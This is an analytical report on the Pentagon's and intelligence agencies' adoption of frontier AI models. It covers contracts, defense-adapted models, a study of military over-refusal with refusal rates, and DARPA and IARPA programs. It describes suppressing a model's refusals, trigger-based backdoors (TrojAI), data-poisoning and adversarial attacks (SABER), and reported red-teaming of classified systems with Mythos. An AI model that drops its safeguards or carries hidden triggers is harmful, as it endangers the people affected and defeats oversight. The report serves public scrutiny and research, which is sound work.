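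Some officials say the government's tools are well behind what they can buy at home. One told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the details suggest that the gap comes more from the tools around the model than from the model itself. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface other software uses to call a model, and didn't work inside an email inbox.

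The same official also said it was impossible to build agents there, which is hard to reconcile with the 870,000 agent sessions and the Pentagon's own classes on building them. The most likely explanation is that agents on GenAI.mil can work with files a user uploads but can't access other systems. German describes a similar limit, saying the site couldn't search secure databases elsewhere, while Palantir's and Ask Sage's products could. The War Department nonetheless claimed in its May 2026 release that staff were cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no example.

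### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS to put AI on classified IL6 and IL7 networks. It added Oracle later that day. It left out Anthropic because of the dispute over permitted uses.

The War Department release calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", which stretches the term. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, brought frontier models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle matter here mainly as hosts, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Reflection is a startup that had raised $2 billion the previous October, and Reuters noted that its backers include a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Michael said the mix included both open-source and proprietary models. Openly released weights have an advantage on an isolated network because the Pentagon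 can install and keep a copy without depending on the developer.

The immediate effect of the agreements is less clear. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were under contract and others were still settling the details, but the outlet described all eight as approved for both levels. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether all of them had full authorization or some were on a fast track toward it. The Pentagon gave no launch dates and didn't say how much it would pay, if anything. Its statement that the companies "will provide resources" for the deployments could mean they will cover some of the cost.

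In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the Pentagon was also working to extend GenAI.mil to the classified levels, IL6 and IL7, and that more models should arrive "within the next few months". ChatGPT and Grok arrived four months later, but at IL5, which is below the classified levels.

### Did approval fall from 18 months to under three?

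Reuters reported in May 2026 that bringing a new AI company onto secret and top-secret networks had taken 18 months or longer, and that the military had cut this to less than three months. The three-month figure came from unnamed AI companies that had recently entered the market, and they had an interest in telling customers and investors that the Pentagon was eager to have them.

The older figure is plausible. Microsoft needed about that long to prepare its top-secret GPT-4 service, but that included building much of the system as well as getting it through review. The evidence for the newer figure is mixed. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July. It launched on August 31, almost seven months after the work began, and only for unclassified data. Grok arrived on GenAI.mil more than eight months after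 the agreement to put it there. Unlike a small classified trial, both had to serve up to three million people.

OpenAI's classified work seems to have gone faster. The company signed its classified update on February 27, and by September 10 Maven's users had not used Claude for "months" and were comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with Grok. That suggests a delay of perhaps four or five months at most.

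A company can also reach three months by counting from a late starting point. If Palantir's platform already has approval at IL6, reviewers only have to examine the new model and its connections. The developer may then count from the day it handed over the weights, leaving out the years of work on the platform. Kahn told DefenseScoop that Anthropic, as the first to arrive, "paved the way" for the others. Less than three months is therefore believable for a new model on an approved platform, but it has not been shown to be the normal time for a company starting from nothing.

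### Intelligence agencies and Claude Mythos

The most detailed accounts of an intelligence agency using a frontier model are about the NSA and Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These accounts come almost entirely from anonymous sources.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations. It cited two sources, one of whom said that use was spreading elsewhere in the Defense Department. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The NSA did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

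In June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using Claude Mythos to attack other systems (relayed in Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the same story, says the offensive use was unconfirmed. At the rough cost of $500,000 per engineer used earlier, six engineers would cost Anthropic $3 million a year, more than the Pentagon had obligated under the company's 2025 agreement. If the story is right, the NSA was drawing some of Anthropic's scarcest staff away from other work, whoever paid them.

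Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, then said publicly that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The official disputed Warner's account but took for granted that the NSA had used the model. Together with the earlier reports, this makes NSA access close to certain, though the evidence of offensive use still comes from anonymous sources.

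The same official said that the red teams had obtained Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access. An intelligence agency can therefore get one of the most capable models in existence without a conventional defense contract, and perhaps without paying much. It can also lose access abruptly. After the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, although one person told Defense One that the agency might keep earlier versions. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported on June 27 that the government had allowed Anthropic to restore some access, but did not establish whether the NSA's analysts were among those who got it back.

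### The argument over testing speed

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected in 2025 that the Pentagon was adopting frontier models faster than anyone could properly test them. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescale of the four awards, and that the department had just halved the size of its main office for operational testing. She thought the commercial models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. She argued that even trials are risky, because an outsider might extract military data from a model trained on it, or an adversary might plant hidden behavior in the training material. Office use also worried her, since small errors in routine documents can accumulate and affect a commander's decision.

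Shanahan was more relaxed about experiments. "Play around with it," he told DefenseScoop, but he wanted much more confidence before anyone relied on a model in operations. He said that confidence should come from both the developers' test results and the government's own tests.

The Pentagon answered that it would assess the models' risks and opportunities during the prototype work and was managing risk throughout to protect its people, data and missions. In August 2026 an official took a bolder tone, telling Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" to experiment and deploy faster than its adversaries. This argument has some merit. Kahn called the May agreements "long overdue" and told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models learn sooner that each makes different mistakes. She also said that users needed training against automation bias, the habit of trusting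 a machine too readily.

Khlaaf's objection to the awards themselves is weak, because a prototype contract pays for the period in which testing is supposed to happen. More than 14 months passed between OpenAI's award and ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil. Her worry about leaks is also less pressing where a model only retrieves classified data, but it would fully apply if the Pentagon trained models on that data, which it was reportedly discussing in early 2026.

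Her case is stronger on whether the models are good enough for the work. Officials have publicly described only security checks, which test whether an attacker can break in, whether data can leak, and whether the model can escape. A model could pass all of them and still misread one intelligence report in fifty. The Pentagon has published no error rates for the models on Maven or GenAI.mil, so outsiders can't tell whether it measured those rates before deploying the models.

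## Models adapted for defense and intelligence users

A defense-adapted model is a commercial model that a developer or contractor has changed for military or intelligence users. Without such changes, a commercial model on a military network can refuse routine military questions, misread defense paperwork or write in a tone meant for consumers. The simplest change, which takes little work, is to add standing instructions that the model reads before each question, such as to answer in the format of an intelligence report. Deeper changes take engineers away from other work, so they are a better sign that defense money is influencing what a developer works on.

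### Further training on military text

In November 2024 the data company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3's weights are free to download and alter, so Scale AI could adapt the model itself. The company trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024).

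They began with supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model many questions with good answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more likely. They then used human feedback to change the model's tone. Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal work, said reviewers supplied the answer they would have preferred, following the intelligence agencies' style guides.

EdgeRunner AI, a startup that makes military models, has published far more about its method. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the team adapted gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with publicly released weights. One language model summarized each military document, a second turned passages into questions and answers, and a third corrected or discarded the bad ones. A page of a truck manual, for example, might become a question about how often to change the oil. The process produced 1.6 million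 records, and the team completed more than 40 full training runs to find the best settings.

The team then compared its model with the much larger GPT-5 on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven, where a tie means only that chance could explain the difference. On the 142-question cyber test, EdgeRunner made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting and still tied. Its win on a 5,000-question test of general military knowledge is firmer, with about 5 percent fewer errors at that setting. But the company generated that test with a version of the process that produced its training data, which probably helped its model.

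### Fewer refusals

Military users often ask about violence for legitimate reasons. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* gives the example of a planner who needs to know how an adversary might attack a US base. Tadross told DefenseScoop that models on secure government networks still refused to answer some questions about war planning, or told officers to seek a diplomatic solution. In his demonstration, an ordinary commercial model refused to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, while Defense Llama answered in several paragraphs.

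A seller's demonstration proves little, but a later test suggests that the problem is real. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe. They put the questions to 31 public models, including these four:

| Model | Answered | Refused outright | Evasive, blank or lacked information |
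|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT-5.2 would not necessarily refuse 95 percent of a soldier's ordinary requests. The authors also work for EdgeRunner, which sells an alternative. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other three models is too large to dismiss.

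The EdgeRunner model, trained on 1.6 million military records, answered no more of the veterans' questions than gpt-oss-20b did. Both answered 3 percent. When the researchers altered the EdgeRunner model to suppress refusals, it answered 69.5 percent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. A stronger alteration raised the share answered to 93 percent but lowered scores by 14 percent on military tasks and nearly 6 percent on general ones.

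FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military model should never learn the unwanted refusals, though they would keep other protections. Their results show the limits of quickly altering a finished model. They are weaker evidence about Claude or ChatGPT, whose developers control the whole training process and can probably make more precise changes.

A model's answer can also be worse than a refusal. The Intercept (2024) reported criticism of an advertisement in which Defense Llama gave advice about blowing up a building. Scale AI replied that its marketing wasn't meant to accurately represent what the product can do.

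### Safeguards around the model

A developer can let a model refuse fewer requests and still block some with separate software. This software often uses classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as "allowed" and "needs review". Staff can then examine the flagged cases, though they need security clearances to do this on a classified network.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would run its own safeguards on the Pentagon's classified networks, update the classifiers and keep cleared staff involved. It ruled out supplying "guardrails off" models. It accused unnamed rivals of reducing or removing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies.

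Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security, fits that accusation only in part. Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less when handling classified information but went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. The AI blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, adds that Claude Gov had classifiers that could block or flag requests, and engineers who could monitor use. His account rests partly on private sources. If it is right, Anthropic already had most of the safeguards that OpenAI presented as an improvement, though OpenAI also obtained a written term limiting deployment to the cloud.

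### Connections to military software

Many military uses require connecting a model to another system but not changing its weights. OpenAI joined a team led by the defense software company Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. If an operator said "search the north side of the harbor", the model might produce coordinates and a search pattern, which other software would send to the drones.

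The engineering difficulty is connecting the model to the software, because the model has to produce commands in exactly the right format and the software has to reject impossible ones. OpenAI said the project complied with its usage policy. That claim is easier to accept if the model only translates orders than if it also fills in details the operator left out, such as which boat to follow.

### What adaptation costs

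Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the cost of adapting their models, but the amount of training can be roughly estimated. Suppose a developer trained a base model on 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A military set of 1.6 million records, at 300 tokens each, contains 480 million tokens. Ten passes through that set, the number EdgeRunner used for its final model, would total 4.8 billion tokens, or about one two-thousandth of the original training.

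The table adds staff, again assumed to cost $500,000 a year each, and automatic checks on the 25 million questions from the earlier example, at half a cent per question.

| Work in the first year | Illustrative cost | Share of base model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run of further training | $240,000 | 0.05% |
| Ten people to prepare text, reduce refusals and test the results | $5 million | 1% |
| Automatic checks on questions | $125,000 | 0.03% |
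| Six cleared engineers working with users | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Four engineers to connect one military system | $2 million | 0.4% |

Adapting the model in this example would cost about $10 million, or 2 percent of the base model's cost, and almost all of that would pay for people. Forty training runs instead of one would add about $9 million, and some of the work has to be redone whenever the developer replaces the base model. The $10 million total is about five times the $2 million that HigherGov records as obligated under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which has a ceiling of $200 million.

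### Claude Gov and the other government models

A product with "government" in its name may use an altered model or run the ordinary one in a more secure setting. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes ChatGPT Gov as a customized version of ChatGPT that can run in Microsoft's government cloud, with administrative controls to help agencies meet cybersecurity rules. Those features don't require changing the model's weights.

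| Product | Known changes | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Fewer refusals of classified material; better handling of defense documents, languages and cybersecurity data | Agencies working with classified information |
| OpenAI "Mission Models" | Testing and refinement for national security; details blacked out | The Pentagon |
| Defense Llama | Training on doctrine and law, fewer refusals, intelligence writing style | Users of Scale AI's Donovan platform |
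| ChatGPT Gov | Secure hosting and administrative controls | Federal agencies |
| Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil | "Government-tuned", with the tuning unspecified | Pentagon staff |

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a frontier developer changing its own model for defense and intelligence customers. Anthropic announced it in June 2025, when agencies were already using it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, called the models "custom-built" and said they drew on users' feedback. Anthropic gave no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes improved on ordinary Claude. In March 2026 thezvi noted that nobody had accused Claude Gov of refusing a request it should have accepted, even during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Officials had every reason to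 mention such a refusal, so the lack of complaints is some evidence that there wasn't one.

There is much less evidence that the models on GenAI.mil were specially trained. Vincent calls them "government-tuned", which could refer to standing instructions, altered safeguards or new weights. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* identifies Google's version on the platform as Gemini for Government. According to Reuters, many companies were building custom military tools in February 2026, mostly for unclassified networks. However, a custom tool can contain a standard model.

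### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon's most controversial request for an adapted model appears in a contract document it released to The Intercept. The document lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" and defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't describe the problem sets or say which requests the models should stop refusing.

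The document is labeled P00003. In a separate paper dated February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government agreed to a contract version with that label. The dispute is over whether the version they agreed to contained the phrase.

The Intercept put that question to the Justice Department lawyer defending the Pentagon in the outlet's records lawsuit. The lawyer said the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

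Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's technology chief, then called the outlet and blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". He suggested the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised to explain how officials had come to release it and why a government lawyer had confirmed it, then stopped replying. Several days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

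OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. If the February 6 version had included the phrase and the February 27 version had replaced it, Bliss's statement would still be true but Evans's would be false.

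OpenAI's account is plausible and fits its public statement on February 28 that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The final February 6 text could show whether OpenAI accepted the phrase, but neither side gave it to The Intercept. Even an unredacted copy of the February 27 version wouldn't show this, because OpenAI could have accepted the phrase on February 6 and negotiated its removal three weeks later. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses.

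Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her reading goes further than the wording, because a model that seldom refuses can still run behind classifiers that block requests. If GPT-5.2 was typical of OpenAI's models at the time, the Pentagon could also have wanted far fewer refusals of questions like the veterans' without asking for help with chemical weapons. But the released definition makes no exception for requests that a model should refuse. A careful contract would list those requests, or at least name the test used to measure the drop in refusals.

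### Training on classified data

Further training has so far relied mainly on unclassified text. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* relays that such training would bring new security risks, because parts of a secret report could remain in the model's weights.

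Under the plan, a copy of the model would be trained in a data center approved for classified work. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with clearance, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would first measure how well the models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but the reported plan doesn't settle who would own the trained model, which would combine the developer's weights with what the model had learned from government secrets. Even if the developer owned the model, the company couldn't sell it to ordinary customers. The Pentagon would presumably need the developer's permission to copy the model or move it to another company's servers. Unless a contract resolves this, each side could restrict the other's use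 of the model.

### Separate branches or better general models

Most of the evidence suggests that adapted models end up as separate branches. Only people working in classified environments can use Claude Gov, and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the planned classified versions as separate models for military use. The published measurements also show no general benefit. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner with the model it came from on six general tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and found no significant change in 17 of the 18 comparisons and a decline in one. They described their training as adding knowledge, and examples of step-by-step reasoning made the results worse.

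That experiment used a small model and mostly factual questions, so it can't rule out gains from harder work, such as training agents to operate military software. The contract language that The Intercept obtained suggests wider effects, since all four agreements mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". But that phrase could refer to the military versions alone, and it describes an aim rather than a measured result like EdgeRunner's scores.

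A developer could still reuse some of the work. Anthropic lists languages and the interpretation of cybersecurity data among Claude Gov's improvements, and civilian customers need both. If its staff collected unclassified text in a neglected dialect for an intelligence agency, they could also train the next general model on it, provided the contract allowed it. Engineers with security clearances could also share lessons that aren't secret with their colleagues, for example that an agent loses track of long tables.

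Military work is also likely to affect what public models refuse. In Scale AI's demonstration, the commercial model refused a question about Iran's tactics that a student or journalist might ask. If developers learn from military users how to distinguish such questions from requests for help with an attack, they can correct the public model too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said publicly that its military work led to such a change.

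## DARPA and intelligence research programs

In recent programs, DARPA's AI money has gone mostly to universities and security companies. Frontier developers have mainly supplied models and advice, and in DARPA's best-known AI contest they provided the models for free. Research agencies' programs are a natural place to look for defense money that pays to train frontier models, because these agencies can fund work before anyone has a product to sell. Contracts for chatbots and adapted models, by contrast, start with a model the developer has already trained.

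### How DARPA chooses its AI work

DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. A program manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins for three to five years, picks a problem and pays several outside teams to try different solutions. For example, in April 2026 DARPA opened a 34-month program on the mathematics of how AI agents communicate. *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) offered several awards of up to $2 million for the first phase, which lasts 16 months. The agency also funds "seedlings", small projects that test whether an idea deserves a full program, and offers prizes to attract people who wouldn't normally bid for defense work.

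Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President requested $5.039 billion for 2027. That money covers everything from biology to aircraft, and the share for AI is hard to isolate. For a sense of scale, DARPA's 2026 request included two budget lines that cover AI work. According to HigherGov, it sought $360.5 million for *Emerging Opportunities*, a new line for basic research, and $345.6 million for *Advanced Enabling Technologies*. The second line also covers electronics, quantum science and materials, so the sum of the two is not an AI budget.

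DARPA's AI office has changed how it describes its work. In 2024, DARPA's *About the Information Innovation Office* listed aims to "create state-of-the-art AI", apply it, and counter its threats. In May 2026 the office went back to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under which it had funded early computing research. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* now emphasizes AI that uses far less energy and that troops can trust and understand. However, web pages are weak evidence of a change in strategy, and DARPA (2026) still wrote of "building the future of artificial intelligence" when it announced the new name.

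An executive order directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and DARPA is changing its public materials to comply. The AI Forge program is now called SI Forge, with no announced change in its research.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, told the Senate in May 2026 that he had brought DARPA, CDAO and several other offices together under his leadership (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). He therefore oversees both DARPA and the agreements with frontier developers. He had also cut the Pentagon's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, and the AI entry on the shorter list is "applied artificial intelligence". At the same hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that private companies, not government-funded laboratories, were leading in AI.

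### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented case of DARPA working with frontier developers is the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Contestants had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. OpenAI cited this work in 2024 when it explained why it had relaxed its ban on military uses.

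Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on real software, including programs used in health care and critical infrastructure. The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves, basing them on past ones, so that a model couldn't just recall a published repair (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical paper, the systems could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved commercial models and the resources needed to build the systems.

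A working repair earned up to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned at most two. Later submissions earned fewer points, and a team with many wrong submissions lost part of its score. These rules favored systems that would save software maintainers work over those that would create more of it by raising many false alarms.

#### Prizes and donated models

DARPA planned a total of $29.5 million in prizes for its AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA, 2024). Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won $4 million in the final. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million for teams that integrated their technology into real infrastructure software. Every finalist had to release its system as open source.

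The frontier developers won none of this money. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, along with technical support, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The credits totaled $1.05 million at face value, but they cost the developers less because face value is based on the price customers pay for computing.

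The seven teams spent less than half of their combined budget in the scored round, where each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a presentation by Carney, the program's manager, puts their total spending at $359,000, of which only $82,000 went to models. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94 percent of model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. If both sources count the same spending, the teams spent roughly $77,000 on those two companies' models during the round. Development and practice runs would have added to that.

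#### What the systems found

| Result | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 at first, later 25 |

The organizers originally counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so some early reports give lower success rates. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 real flaws, meaning ones that nobody had planted, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

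Better AI was only one of several differences that could explain the apparently dramatic improvement over the semifinal. The final also had different flaws, larger budgets and teams with another year of practice. Each developer's donation per team had risen from $5,000 to $50,000.

To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues searched for the final's 63 planted flaws using only fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing found 34. The contestants' systems found 22 that it missed, many in code that an input could reach only if it followed a complicated format or passed a logical check. A language model can read the code and work out what such an input must look like, but random changes rarely produce one.

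Reliability affected the final ranking more than clever AI did. Team Atlanta scored 393 points, against 219 for second-place Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working throughout. Two strong rivals lost ground after the organizers released a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed their systems. Another team's main computer ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using fairly ordinary techniques could have finished in the top three.

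#### The $152 figure

DARPA's most quoted result is a cost of about $152 per task, which the agency compares with the hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. This comparison understates the cost per flaw. Carney counts a proof, a patch, an assessment of a warning or a "bundle" linking them as a success, so one flaw could produce several successes for each of seven teams. The $359,000 spent would cover about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but the teams patched only 43 different planted flaws, or about $8,300 per flaw. That figure is too high for someone running a single system because it includes seven teams' duplicated work, but it is more relevant to a software maintainer than the cost per task.

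Patches also need checking. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, an input that triggered each flaw and asked it to write a fix. It correctly fixed 33 of the 63 for about $120 in model fees. Another 20 of its patches passed every automatic test but were wrong, for example because they hid the crash without fixing its cause. Finding those errors took one person about a week. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer, that week would cost around 80 times as much as the model.

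#### How later models overtook the contest

The finalists relied on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Because these models made many mistakes, the teams built complex systems around them. One system had 53 components, and Team Atlanta's had eight different agents for writing patches.

Eight months after the final, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made much of that machinery seem outdated. Zhang and colleagues call newer systems' performance at finding and repairing flaws "striking" and expect stronger models to allow much simpler designs. They still see a use for the older tools, because a model can report a flaw that doesn't exist or give different answers to the same question, whereas a reproducible crash is strong evidence of a real one. They did not rerun the contest with Mythos, so its lead on these flaws has not been measured.

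Anthropic paid for that advance privately. The contest may have helped developers by showing them what security experts needed from a model, and they could study its open-source systems for free. But the public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI trained a model differently because of it. DARPA mainly paid for seven systems that use models. Those systems are still useful to the public, and DARPA also gave researchers unusually detailed results.

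### AI for mathematics

DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics program, or expMath, comes closer to paying for new AI. It funds "co-authors" that help mathematicians break a hard problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and prove them. For instance, to show that a complicated network always has some property, a mathematician might first prove it for small networks and then prove that adding a connection never destroys it. Choosing useful steps like these is slow, and DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* says people still do it by hand.

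In March 2026 DARPA selected 13 university-based teams, according to UCLA, which leads one of them. UCLA's contract is worth up to $5,046,736 over three years. HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* lists 43 bids and about $443,000 obligated, or 9 percent of the maximum. The University of Maryland and MIT share a $2.6 million award, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery with AI*. If the other awards average the same as these two, all 13 would total about $50 million.

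The university teams don't have to train a large language model from scratch. UCLA's project combines recent language models with theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof. The cyber contest also uses specialized software to test what a commercial developer's general model proposes.

DARPA justified expMath by pointing to a "wide gap" between the best AI and research in pure mathematics. That argument became outdated within months of the awards. Private companies have since closed much of the gap, and by late 2026 their models were solving major open problems. The program could still produce better ways for mathematicians to direct and check such models.

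### Attacks on military AI

Another DARPA program, SABER, looks for weaknesses in AI systems the military already uses. Researchers have shown in controlled conditions that an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, steal a model, or put a printed pattern on an object so that a camera system misidentifies it. Nobody knows how well these attacks would work in battle. A pattern that hides a truck from a drone in a laboratory might fail if the truck is muddy or the drone approaches from another angle.

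DARPA's *SABER* describes a plan to build an AI red team and equip it to test whether attacks on AI systems change what happens on a mission. A lower accuracy score wouldn't be enough to show this. The solicitation covers autonomous vehicles and aircraft. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the program, told DARPA that no well-developed capability for such tests existed.

SABER partly answers the criticism that the Pentagon deploys AI faster than it can test it, but the systems in the solicitation are quite different from a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports. A red team that can fool a drone's camera might not notice that a language model on Maven had misread a document.

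### AI Forge and the frontier developers

AI Forge gives frontier developers a more direct role. DARPA created it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with developers on testing. Its research topics include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (preventing a model from causing harm even if it behaves badly).

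Eight frontier AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defense and intelligence agencies helped define the research problems, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Universities will lead the projects, and the companies are supposed to contribute models, computing power and expertise. A copy of DARPA's request for information posted by a contracting website describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year, with several expected annually (DARPA).

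Nearly 130 responses arrived. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

DARPA (2026) argues that industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for military needs such as connecting AI to decades-old equipment, which few other customers own, but less so for interpretability, which developers such as Anthropic already employ researchers to study. Public money could still support university research on interpretability that a company wouldn't choose to do or publish.

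AI Forge could also let developers influence government research. If eight companies help write the research questions and supply the models, university researchers may end up solving the companies' problems at public expense. That isn't necessarily bad, because everyone would benefit from a better way to detect dangerous models, but it could make the program a small indirect subsidy to the companies.

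### IARPA and In-Q-Tel

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. Its TrojAI program, which began in 2019, dealt with AI models that an attacker has secretly altered. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, it might recognize every stop sign except those with a yellow sticker, which it reads as speed limit signs. Research teams received collections of trained models and had to build detectors to identify the altered ones.

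A later IARPA program, BENGAL, examines how large language models can mislead an analyst or leak information. Both programs study how existing models fail. Their full cost is hard to establish because IARPA's money comes from the largely secret intelligence budget.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that the CIA helped set up in 1999, invests in young companies whose technology could be useful to intelligence agencies. It usually buys a small stake and may also pay a company to adapt its product. Its early investments included Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth, and Palantir, now the contractor for Maven.

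A start-up with no government customers might use In-Q-Tel's investment of a few million dollars, and the introductions that come with it, to persuade other investors that a market exists. The same amount would pay for almost none of the training at a frontier developer that raises billions at a time. In-Q-Tel is more likely to matter to the smaller companies that prepare secret data, monitor models or connect them to government software.

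### Does DARPA still create AI?

DARPA also supports the development of new AI systems, and the clearest example is an agent that flies fighter jets. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced test flights in which the agent controlled an F-16 under human supervision. DARPA had earlier shown that an agent could fly a jet in a dogfight, and it is now working with the Air Force to convert ordinary F-16s so that many more agents can be tested. Commercial developers have little reason to build such an agent because they have no customers for it outside the military. The agent is also specialized, so its success adds little to the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

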